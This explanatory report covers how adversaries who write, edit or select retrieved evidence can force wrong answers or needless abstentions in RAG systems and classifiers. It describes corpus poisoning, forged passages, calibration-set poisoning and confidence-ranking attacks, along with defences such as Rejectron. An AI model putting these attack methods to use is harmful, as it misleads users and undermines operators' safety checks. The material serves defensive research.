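# Keeping Abstention Reliable When an Adversary Controls the Evidence

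## What is abstention, and how can someone else control the evidence behind it?

Abstention is declining to answer a question because any answer would be unreliable. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, abstains when it replies "I don't know" or says that its documents lack the answer. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses the word more broadly, for any refusal to answer, including a refusal to help with something harmful. This report uses "refusal" for cases such as declining to explain how to build a weapon, and keeps "abstention" for cases such as declining to guess a date the model cannot find, because the two behaviours fail for different reasons.

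Many systems now supplement what a language model learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents for a question and the model answers from them, which gives it access to recent or obscure facts. A simple rule for abstention is to answer if the documents contain the answer and decline otherwise. But strangers write many of those documents, and some of them gain from a particular answer, or from no answer at all. The decision to abstain may not be reliable when a hostile party has written, edited or selected the evidence.

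Text written by outsiders does reach deployed AI systems. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a field test in which researchers posted about ten fabricated topics on three public websites, then queried ten AI-search platforms daily for a week. Of 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited one of the posts and 28.8% repeated a marker that the researchers had planted in the text. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, adds the caveat that four tools searching the English-language web cited one invented concept, but the other topics were mostly not picked up. The average should therefore not be used as the rate for any single tool. Outsiders can also make money this way. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test by the company Podqi in which Perplexity showed risky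 shopping sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Only 9% of the answers that showed such a site included a warning against it.

### One question, from search to decision

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) uses the example question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?" To answer it, a RAG system searches a corpus, which is a collection of documents cut into passages. An embedding model converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. In the small system that Fasolino (2026) built for *In RAG We Trust?*, each list has 384 numbers, and the retriever ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between the question's list and the passage's list. This score measures how similar the passage's subject is to the question's, but not whether the passage is true.

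The retriever keeps the top few passages (three, in Fasolino's system), ideally including a biography of the singer Tami Lynn. Software then assembles a prompt from an instruction, the passages and the question. Fasolino instructs the model to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The decision to answer or abstain is therefore part of the model's reply. Other designs make the decision explicit. Setiawan, for example, had each model fill in a decision, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and its reasoning. A system can also abstain when a confidence score falls below a fixed threshold.

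Telling a model to use only the context can strongly affect whether it answers. With no passages and a prompt to rely on its own knowledge, Fasolino's model answered correctly in 83.7% of 147 runs. With three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to use only the context, it abstained in all 147. The retrieved text had completely displaced the model's memory. This is useful when the memory is wrong, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the text. The test covered one 8-billion-parameter model and 37 distinct questions about well-known things, so the effect may be stronger or weaker elsewhere.

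Abstention is unreliable even when nobody is attacking. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features that the video game *Minecraft* gained after the document collection ended. One question was about the armor points of copper horse armor. The right response was to admit that the information was missing. One model instead said that the item did not exist and so answered 0; the correct answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and do not count it as abstention. A single round of retrieval raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 model configurations. Letting the model request up to two more rounds lowered it again in 30 of the 40, to an average of 46.4%. The effect of an attack therefore has to be measured against an imperfect baseline like this one.

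### Answerable is not the same as true

Deciding to answer a question involves two judgments. The first is whether the context supplies an answer, a property called answerability. The second is whether that answer is true.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines answerability exactly. A question Q has sufficient context C if and only if some answer A′ exists that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. The definition deliberately makes no reference to the correct answer, because a system in use has no answer key to consult. Joren and colleagues point out that a sufficient context can therefore contain an incorrect answer.

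Setiawan replaced "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" throughout the biography. The altered passage is still fluent and on the subject. The question is answerable from the passage, which gives a person's name and ties it to the song, but the answer is false. Even a flawless answerability check would let this passage through.

If the original biography were absent, the evidence would be missing, meaning that the context would not contain an answer. The altered biography is misleading evidence, which is context that contains and supports a wrong answer. In Setiawan's tests, three small models answered 41.6% of questions with misleading evidence even though they were explicitly told to abstain when the context was insufficient. Arguably, they followed the instruction, since the context was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

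Joren and colleagues also class contradictory context as insufficient. If the retriever returns both the genuine biography and the forged one, with nothing to show which is right, the question is no longer answerable, and a system that applies the definition faithfully will abstain. The same forgery can therefore cause either a wrong answer or a needless abstention, depending on what the retriever returns with it.

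The two judgments can also differ without any forgery, because a model can misread a good passage. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats passage support and answer correctness as distinct targets. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found that they require different signals. However, Wagner's unanswerable questions are defective in themselves (they rest on a false premise, for example) and involve no retrieved documents. Wagner measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across five models, classifiers trained on the confidence of the model's output reached 0.54 to 0.67, while those trained on its internal activations reached 0.97 to 0.99.

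The second range overstates how well the internal signal works, because a crude classifier that looked only at the words of the question scored 0.87 on the same benchmark. On real users' questions with false premises, the internal signal fell to between 0.69 and 0.78, and trained output confidence to between 0.50 and 0.58. A smaller gap remains, and it counts against any system that combines both judgments in one confidence score.

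### Measuring abstention

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes an abstaining system as a pair of functions. The function f produces an answer for input x, and g(x) equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. The *answer rate* is the average of g(x), which is the share of questions the system answers. The paper's term for this is coverage, which means something else in conformal prediction, a method for producing sets of candidate answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the questions the system answers. It equals the average of error × g(x), divided by the answer rate.

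*False abstention* is abstaining on a question that the system should have answered. Its rate is the number of false abstentions divided by the number of questions the system should have answered. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) calls the opposite mistake *false commitment*. Its multiple-choice test includes each question twice, once with the right option and once with a wrong option in its place, and choosing any option in the second version counts as false commitment.

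Here are ten invented questions. The system abstains when its confidence is below 0.60.

| Question | Context contains | Candidate answer | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right answer | right | 0.95 | answer |
| 2 | right answer | right | 0.92 | answer |
| 3 | forged answer | wrong | 0.90 | answer |
| 4 | right answer | right | 0.85 | answer |
| 5 | right answer | right | 0.80 | answer |
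| 6 | right answer | wrong | 0.70 | answer |
| 7 | right answer | right | 0.55 | abstain |
| 8 | forged answer | wrong | 0.50 | abstain |
| 9 | no answer | wrong | 0.30 | abstain |
| 10 | no answer | wrong | 0.20 | abstain |

The system answers six of ten questions, an answer rate of 60%. Two of those answers are wrong (questions 3 and 6), so selective risk is 2/6, or 33%. The context contains the right answer for six questions, and the system abstains on one of them, question 7, so the false abstention rate is 1/6, or 17%. Setiawan uses a stricter denominator that keeps only the questions a model gets right when it has good evidence. That would exclude question 6 and make the rate 1/5.

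If the forger had left question 3 alone and the system had answered it correctly, selective risk would have been 1/6 and the answer rate would still have been 60%. An operator who monitors only the answer rate would therefore not notice this attack.

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches the frequency of being right: of all answers given with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct. The usual summary of how far a system falls short is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

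ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins. On the ten questions, scoring every candidate answer gives an ECE of 0.17 with two equal-width bins and 0.32 with ten. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a system that is usually right can score well by reporting uniformly high confidence. For example, a system that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for abstention because no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers.

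Abstention depends on ranking answers well by confidence, as shown by the *risk-coverage curve*, which plots selective risk against answer rate as the threshold moves. In the table, the system answers two questions with no errors at a threshold of 0.91. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 admits the forged answer to question 3, which raises the risk to 1/3. If that passage had been genuine, the system could have answered five questions before making an error. A confident forgery near the top of the ranking raises the selective risk at every threshold low enough to admit it.

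### What the adversary controls

*Retrieved But Not Reliable (2026)*, a survey of attacks on RAG, divides the system into the corpus, which determines what information is available, the retriever, which selects from it, and the generator, which determines how the answer uses the selection. An adversary can affect all three stages without changing the model's weights. Judging a defence depends on knowing which inputs the adversary can write to.

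*Corpus poisoning* means adding documents to the corpus so that the retriever finds them and they influence answers. It requires the least access. If the corpus is the open web, anyone who can publish a page can try it. The added text must outrank other documents and then sway the answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 attack papers in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and classified 42 of them as covering attacks that plant content before retrieval.

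Fasolino's adversary instead edits passages after retrieval, through a compromised cache or a document store open to tampering. This requires more access, but the adversary no longer has to get a passage ranked highly enough to be retrieved. Where several models work together and read one another's answers, an adversary can also use messages from other agents. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, kept the question the same but showed models a fabricated conversation in which every peer gave the same wrong answer.

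An adversary may also control the stream of questions, choosing which ones arrive or which ones to attack. This can do damage without a single false sentence, because a selective risk of 5% on ordinary questions is a poor guide to the risk on a stream of the hardest ones. Hu and Su's attacker combines this power with control of the evidence, aiming its false messages at the questions where the model is least sure. Xu and colleagues make a related distinction between attacks on questions known in advance and attacks on whole families of future questions. They count 31 of 64 attack papers in the second group, but only 2 of 56 defence papers.

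The remaining target is the *calibration set*, the held-out labelled examples that fix the threshold. Here the adversary acts before any user asks a question. Even random label errors can do a lot of damage. In *IntroConformal* (2026), randomly flipping 15% of the calibration labels for a model that describes images raised abstention from 25% to 77%, while the error rate stayed under its target. Because the flips were random, this result does not show what an adversary could achieve by choosing the labels deliberately.

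The operator can also be the attacker. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It trains its model to be unsure about those people while still predicting the correct label, then uses that uncertainty to justify sending them into a slow review. Because the operator here is not a victim who can install defences, the check has to come from outside. The paper proposes that an auditor test calibration on a reference dataset, with cryptographic proofs that the reported confidence came from the deployed model.

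### Forced answers and forced abstentions

An outside adversary can attack the decision to abstain in two ways. A *forced answer* makes the system answer wrongly when it should abstain, and a *forced abstention* makes it abstain when it could have answered correctly. Xu and colleagues call these attacks on integrity and availability, respectively. Some poisoned documents are designed only to cause refusals. Work on poisoned calibration data addresses the same two kinds of attack. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) aims for prediction sets that an attacker can neither shrink nor inflate. Shrinking a set may remove the right answer, and inflating it makes the system look more uncertain than it is.

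Each aim has a trivial defence that leaves the system open to the other. If the system in the table always abstained, an adversary couldn't make it give a wrong answer, but its false abstention rate would already be 100%, the most an adversary who wanted silence could achieve. If it never abstained, an adversary couldn't silence it, but five of its ten answers would be wrong, including the forged answer to question 8 that the threshold had stopped.

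Less extreme defences involve the same trade-off. Raising the threshold to 0.91 blocks the forgery in question 3, but the system also loses its correct answers to questions 4 and 5. A drop in forced answers is therefore little evidence that a defence works unless the evaluation also reports how many correct answers the same system lost at the same threshold.

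## Why does a confidence threshold stop working when an adversary chooses the evidence?

A confidence threshold is the right tool for abstention as long as the confidence is accurate. The argument goes back to C. K. Chow, whose papers of 1957 and 1970 on pattern recognition asked when a machine should decline to classify an input. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the candidate answer is right. Answering has an expected cost of p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1, which is 1 − p. Abstaining costs c whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is no more expensive than abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, so the system should answer only if

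p ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule. It minimises the expected cost overall because it picks the cheaper option for every question.

An operator who sets c = 0.2 considers one wrong answer as bad as five abstentions, which makes the threshold 0.8. The probability estimate does not have to be exact, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability is on. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with c = 0.2 the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

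### A sound rule with a false input

Suppose a model accurately estimates a 0.55 probability that its answer is right. A forged passage then enters the context, and the model switches to the forged answer. It estimates a 0.95 probability that this new answer is right, but the true probability is 0.05.

| | Before the forgery | After the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of being right | 0.55 | 0.95 |
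| Cost of answering, by that estimate | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Cost of abstaining | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Decision | abstain | answer |
| True probability of being right | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| True expected cost of answering | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The forgery raises the expected loss from the system's decision from 0.20 to 0.95. The rule is still sound, since it would abstain if given the true probability of 0.05, but its input was false.

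The same arithmetic limits the damage an adversary can do on one question. Forcing an answer adds at most 1 − c (here 0.8) to the loss from abstaining. Forcing an abstention adds at most c (0.2) to the loss from answering, and it adds that much only when the lost answer was certain to be right. An operator who sets c low because errors are harmful therefore has more to lose from each forced answer than from each forced abstention, although an adversary could do as much damage by forcing many abstentions.

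*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help when the errors follow a stable pattern that the operator can measure in advance, but an adversary has no reason to follow that pattern.

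Replacing the costs with a fixed target doesn't help either. An operator may set a maximum selective risk and answer as many questions as possible, or set an answer rate and minimise the risk. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proved that both versions lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which ranks inputs by expected error, accepts those below a cutoff and rejects those above it (with a possible coin toss for ties). All three versions fail if an adversary can rearrange the ranking.

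Language models often give poor confidence estimates even without an adversary. *NOVA* (2026) measured the confidence that four models stated in RAG settings with real retrievers, and found an average expected calibration error above 0.4. False passages can make models wrong more often and more definitive when they are wrong. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave two older models, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-8B, 100 questions about common misconceptions, with three passages for each. Of the 74 questions that GPT-4o could answer from memory, it got 38% wrong with passages from Wikipedia and 57% wrong with three false ones. Yigit-Sert also graded the wording of each wrong answer by hand, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definitive. False passages raised GPT-4o's average by 1.6 points, which moved its wrong answers from mostly hedged to mostly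 definitive.

This resembles the jump from 0.55 to 0.95, but the evidence is weak. The two averages are based on about 28 and 42 answers, and assertive wording differs from a numerical score that a system compares with a threshold. The false passages were also written to sound confident, so the model may have partly copied their tone.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Chow's rule needs a probability, but an operator with labelled examples can manage with less. Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained classifier and any score that ranks its answers by confidence. The operator chooses a maximum selective risk and δ, the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. Their algorithm sorts the labelled examples by confidence and tries the middle one's score as the threshold. It counts the errors among the examples that pass, then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If n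 examples pass and k of them are wrong, the upper bound b is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ′

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. If b is under the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold so as to answer more questions. Otherwise it tries a higher one. This binary search takes about log₂ m steps for m examples, and each step is another chance to be misled by luck, so δ′ is δ divided by the number of steps.

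For example, 5,000 examples need 13 steps, so with δ = 0.001, δ′ is about 0.000077. If 1,000 examples pass a threshold and none is wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^1000 = 0.000077, which gives b = 0.94%, low enough to guarantee a selective risk of at most 1%. Geifman and El-Yaniv set this target on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their classifier answered 78.6% of fresh images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

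The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, though the bound may then be far from the target. The proof requires that the labelled examples are independent draws from some distribution and that later inputs come from the same distribution. The calculation of b treats the examples that passed as a random sample of everything that will pass in future. If an adversary alters the later inputs, the earlier error count provides no information about the error rate on them. The allowance δ accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, but not for inputs an adversary has altered. Conformal thresholds, which later sections examine, rest on a similar assumption.

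### Raising the risk without touching accuracy

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed how badly a threshold can fail when that assumption doesn't hold. One target was SelectiveNet, an image classifier with an additional output trained to decide which images to reject. The attacked version used the VGG16 network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, little more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

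The attack raised the share of accepted predictions that were wrong from 0.67% to 7.72% or 8.29%, depending on which of the network's outputs it targeted. Accuracy over all images stayed at 93.54% because the attack did not change any predicted labels.

The higher figure is close to the maximum possible. The network misclassified 6.46% of all images, and the test held the answer rate at 77.8%. If every misclassified image were accepted, selective risk would be 6.46 ÷ 77.8, or 8.30%. The attack reduced the share of the network's errors that the rejection mechanism caught from more than nine in ten to almost none.

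A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per label, and its confidence generally grows with distance from the boundary. The attack moves correctly classified images towards the boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified ones further away. The predicted labels stay the same, so an operator who monitors accuracy will see nothing unusual. The attack needs a smaller change than an ordinary adversarial attack, which must push an image over the boundary. It can also partly succeed, since even one wrong prediction that overtakes a right one in confidence damages the ranking.

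Access to the network makes the attack much stronger. Galil and El-Yaniv tested the EfficientNet network on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, with the same limit of 0.005. The network's selective risk, averaged over all answer rates, was 6.9% without an attack, 18.5% when the attacker had to work from substitute networks, and 55.3% when the attacker could inspect the network itself. In the last case, the top 20% of predictions by confidence were nearly all wrong.

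One weakness of the attack was that the attacker had to know which predictions were correct. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) largely removed this weakness in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They attacked four models that answer questions about images. They altered only the image, by at most 8/255 per pixel, and discarded any change that altered even one character of the answer. They then measured each confidence score's AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the typical AUROC across the model and benchmark combinations fell from between 0.72 and 0.83 to 0.09 or less.

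An attacker without that knowledge used the model's original confidence as a stand-in, lowering confidence where it was high and raising it where it was low. This brought the two scores tested this way to between 0.26 and 0.46. This makes sense because exactly reversing a ranking that is right 80% of the time gives one that is right 20% of the time. An attacker can therefore use a good confidence score to decide whether to raise or lower confidence in each answer.

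In the worst case, an attacked gate designed to accept 10% of wrong answers accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After adjusting for how often the models are naturally wrong, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the attacked gate could leave the system less accurate than if it answered every question. The attackers had full access to the models, which had 2 to 12 billion parameters, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a commercial system.

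### Does adversarial training protect the ranking?

The standard defence against altered images is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by an attack. Researchers disagree about whether it also protects confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv reported that it gave no significant protection against their attack. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that it does help, without any special addition.

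The argument concerns how far an attacker can move the network's uncertainty about a single image. In a problem with two classes, let z be the true probability of the first class and β the amount by which the attacker can shift the prediction. Ordinary training leads the network to predict z, while adversarial training leads it to predict z − β(2z − 1), which is closer to one half. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the prediction drops from 0.90 to 0.82. A less confident network is harder to push into extreme confidence, and a network whose labels are hard to flip is harder to push to the decision boundary, where uncertainty is greatest.

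A confidence threshold depends on how images' scores rank against each other. An attacker who can change each score by at most 0.03 can still reverse the order of two images scored 0.60 and 0.62, while an attacker who can change each score by 0.10 can't reverse the order of two scored 0.60 and 0.95. Adversarial training can therefore reduce how much an attacker can change the scores and still leave the ranking fragile if it also brings the scores closer together.

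Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested the ranking more directly. They compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two network designs, four ways of varying the training images and three random seeds. In the main test, attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. They reported accuracy and AUGRC, which is the share of inputs that the model accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

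| Method (CIFAR-10, larger network) | Accuracy, % | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 68.05 | 7.85 |
| IKL-AT, a 2024 refinement | 69.90 | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP, the best earlier trade-off | 70.29 | 7.68 |
| EV-AT, the new method | 71.84 | 6.52 |

Each figure averages results on clean and attacked images. IKL-AT made fewer errors than plain adversarial training, which on its own should lower AUGRC, but AUGRC rose slightly, so the confidence ranking must have become worse. That difference is small, but the practical problem is large. In one set of tests under attack, three strong earlier methods could keep their error rate at 5% only by answering between 18% and 26% of the images. Those rates assume a threshold chosen using the results on attacked images, and an operator who had to set it beforehand could do worse.

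With the new method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. Amounts of 9 and 1 imply the same 90% probability for the first class as amounts of 90 and 10, but the second pair expresses a firmer judgement. During training, an attack searches for the small image change that most distorts the evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, and an alignment step teaches the network to keep the evidence steady. Without alignment, accuracy in one ablation fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. Aiming the training attack at the evidence seems to matter less, since an ordinary attack on the label gave a slightly better AUGRC (6.38 against 6.67).

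EV-AT improves the trade-off but doesn't solve the problem. Its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was still only about 55 to 56%. The main evaluation also used attacks designed to cause wrong labels. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack would be a more direct test because it changes the model's confidence without changing its labels. Sournac and colleagues list larger networks and datasets as future work.

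### Why a document is not a slightly altered image

Abstaining on every suspicious input lets the adversary force abstentions with little effort. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) examined a defence for handwritten digits that scored well against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, under a measure with no penalty for rejecting an altered image. For 99.3% of the test images, some change of 0.02 or less was enough to make the defence reject. Chen and colleagues therefore set a penalty for rejection that is highest for a clean image and falls as the alteration grows, which in effect makes Chow's c a function of the size of the alteration.

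Documents have no such distance. An altered photograph has an original, and a limit such as 8/255 keeps the two so close that they show the same thing. A forged web page may have no original. Even when it does, the change cannot be imperceptible, because a reader can see any changed word or character, as *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) observes. Counting the changed words doesn't work either. Replacing "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" in Setiawan's example changes very little of the biography but makes its answer false, while a paraphrase could change every sentence and leave the answer intact.

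The two cases also differ in what the system should do. Changing a few pixels in a photograph of a tank should not change the label or the confidence, because the photograph still shows a tank. Adversarial training can enforce this because the right response is known. A retrieved document, however, is supposed to change the model's answer and its confidence. A model trained to ignore a change of name in a biography would resist the forgery but also ignore a genuine correction.

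Error rates from image experiments therefore do not predict those in RAG, which could be higher or lower. The strongest image attackers can inspect the network and alter every input, whereas the author of a web page usually has to write readable text and hope the system retrieves it. But that author can state any falsehood at any length. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of adversarial attack research, calls robustness to small bounded changes a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved, and argues that the problems posed by language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. A guarantee for documents would have to assume some limit on the adversary other than the size of its changes, or hold for arbitrary inputs.

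## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the inputs?

Learning theory offers some guarantees for arbitrary inputs, however far they lie from the training data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that, because of earlier hardness results, a guarantee covering every possible change in the inputs must either assume some structure or let the system abstain on some inputs. The guarantees below do both, letting the system abstain and assuming that the right answers follow a rule simple enough to learn.

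The setting is much simpler than question answering. A fixed rule, called the target, determines whether each input's correct label is positive or negative. The learner (the learning algorithm) is given a class of candidate rules that includes the target, but the target is not identified.

*VC dimension* measures how rich such a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Rules that label numbers positive inside one interval and negative outside it have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two given points, either one alone, or neither, which gives all four labellings, but no interval can contain the first and third of three points without the second. Thresholds, which label everything on one side of a cutoff positive, have VC dimension 1. When test inputs resemble the training examples, a learner with n labelled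 examples and a class of VC dimension d can reach an error rate of order d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Few errors anywhere, few rejections on familiar inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, asked how much of this survives when the test inputs can come from anywhere. Let P be the distribution of the training examples and Q the distribution of the test inputs. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to answer. *PQ learning* requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

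Pr over P (x is outside S) + Pr over Q (x is inside S and h(x) is wrong) ≤ ε

The first term counts abstentions on inputs like the training data, and the second counts errors on the test inputs. The learner has to satisfy this for every P and every Q.

The definition counts abstentions on P because Q might consist entirely of inputs unlike anything in training, in which case abstaining on all of them would be right. The error term also differs from selective risk because it divides the number of wrong answers by all test inputs, not just the answered ones. A system that answers 2% of test inputs and gets half of those wrong has an error term of only 1%.

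### Repeating one mistake

Suppose the operator fixes h and S before the test inputs arrive, as with the confidence thresholds in the previous section. If S contains a single input that h gets wrong, an adversary can submit it repeatedly until nearly every answer is an error. High accuracy hardly helps, because even if h errs on only one input in a million, the adversary needs to find just one such input.

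Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with 56,000 training images of eight lower-case handwritten letters. For each letter, a simulated adversary took one image that a classifier had mislabelled and made 3,000 near-copies, changing one pixel in each by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. These near-copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, the network with a built-in rejection output, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% on the adversarial set.

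The alternative was to look at the test images before deciding what to reject. A second classifier learned to tell training images from test images, and the system rejected whatever looked clearly like a test image. At a suitable threshold, the system made few errors on the adversarial set and rejected few ordinary letters. Near-copies of eight images are probably about the easiest attack to spot, so this result shows that the method can work but doesn't test it against harder attacks.

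An adversary can keep repeating an input that a fixed rule gets wrong, so the rule is reliable only if it abstains on every input it might get wrong. That can mean answering almost nothing. For example, if the target is an interval and every training example is negative, the positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. The rule then has to abstain in every gap, and almost every new input falls in one.

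The learner can use the test batch to decide where to abstain. To raise the error rate, the adversary has to place many inputs where h is wrong, and the learner can see where those inputs are, though not their labels. Many test inputs in a region with no training examples are a good reason to abstain there rather than everywhere.

### Rejectron on an interval

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Rejectron. In an invented example, the ten training examples are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all negative. The test batch is 1.5, 2.4, 3.6, 5.2, 6.31, 6.32, 6.33, 6.34, 8.1 and 9.7. The learner does not know that the positive interval runs from 6.2 to 6.6. Let ε = 0.2, so the learner tolerates errors on two of the ten test inputs.

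1. Rejectron fits a rule h to the training examples. Since they are all negative, h can label everything negative.
2. It then looks for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. The rival's interval has to fit between two neighbouring whole numbers. The best choice lies between 6 and 7, say from 6.1 to 6.9, and covers four test inputs.
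3. The rival disagrees with h on 40% of the batch, which exceeds ε. Rejectron therefore rejects the region of disagreement, from 6.1 to 6.9.
4. It repeats the search on the remaining six test inputs. No gap now contains more than one, so the best rival disagrees with h on 10% of the batch. This is within ε, and Rejectron stops.

The system labels every input outside the rejected region negative and abstains on those inside it. It answers six of the ten test inputs, all correctly. Without abstention, it would have mislabeled the cluster of four.

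In the general algorithm, each rival's score is the share of the batch on which it disagrees with h, minus n + 1 times the share of training examples on which it disagrees. One disagreement on a training example lowers the score by more than disagreement on the whole batch can raise it, so the highest-scoring rival always fits the training data.

Errors stay low because the target, which fits the training data perfectly, is itself one of the possible rivals. If h were wrong on more than ε of the answered batch, the target would score above ε and Rejectron could not have stopped. The search ends within 1/ε rounds because each round removes more than ε of the batch.

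Rejections of honest inputs stay low for a different reason. Rejectron never rejects a training example, because h and all its rivals agree on every one. Honest test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a rejected region that contains no training examples is unlikely to contain many honest inputs. The VC dimension limits how many differently shaped regions the rules can define, and so how easily one could miss all the training examples by luck.

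### How strong is the guarantee?

In the strongest version, the adversary sees the training examples, the target, h and the honest test inputs, and can then replace as many test inputs as it likes with anything at all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors in the tampered batch and the share of the original honest inputs that Rejectron would reject are each at most

√((2d ÷ n) × log₂ 2n) + (1 ÷ n) × log₂(1 ÷ δ)

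For intervals (d = 2) and δ = 0.01, this is 7.6% with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs, and 0.9% with a million of each. The guarantee is therefore meaningful but needs a lot of data, even for one of the simplest classes.

No algorithm could do much better than this in general. For every d, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class on which no learner can bring the sum of errors and rejections below a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. At that rate, halving this sum takes four times as many labelled examples, whereas halving the error at the ordinary rate of d/n takes twice as many.

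The number of abstentions on the test inputs themselves has a looser limit:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If an adversary supplies 30% of the inputs and the rest come from P, the distance is at most 0.3. A system that rejects 1% of inputs from P then rejects at most 31% of test inputs. If P and Q don't overlap, the bound sets no limit, and the system may abstain on every test input.

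However, the adversary cannot use its own inputs to get many honest ones rejected, because the limit on rejections of the original batch also covers the honest inputs that the adversary left alone. In this model, the adversary can therefore force abstentions mainly on inputs it has tampered with.

Rejectron also relies on finding the best-fitting rule in the class, which can take impractically long for rich classes, a problem researchers are still working on. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead fits a polynomial to the labelled examples, then uses unlabelled examples from both distributions to decide what to reject.

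### When inputs arrive one at a time

Most deployed systems have to start answering before they have seen all their test inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies a stream of T inputs. In each round, either nature draws an input from a fixed distribution or the adversary injects one of its choice. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the true label, but it is never told which inputs were injected. The adversary can inject as many inputs as it wants but cannot falsify a label.

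Performance is measured by the *combined error*:

combined error = wrong predictions in any round + abstentions in honest rounds

Abstaining on an injected input costs nothing. Without that allowance, the adversary could run up the total simply by injecting more.

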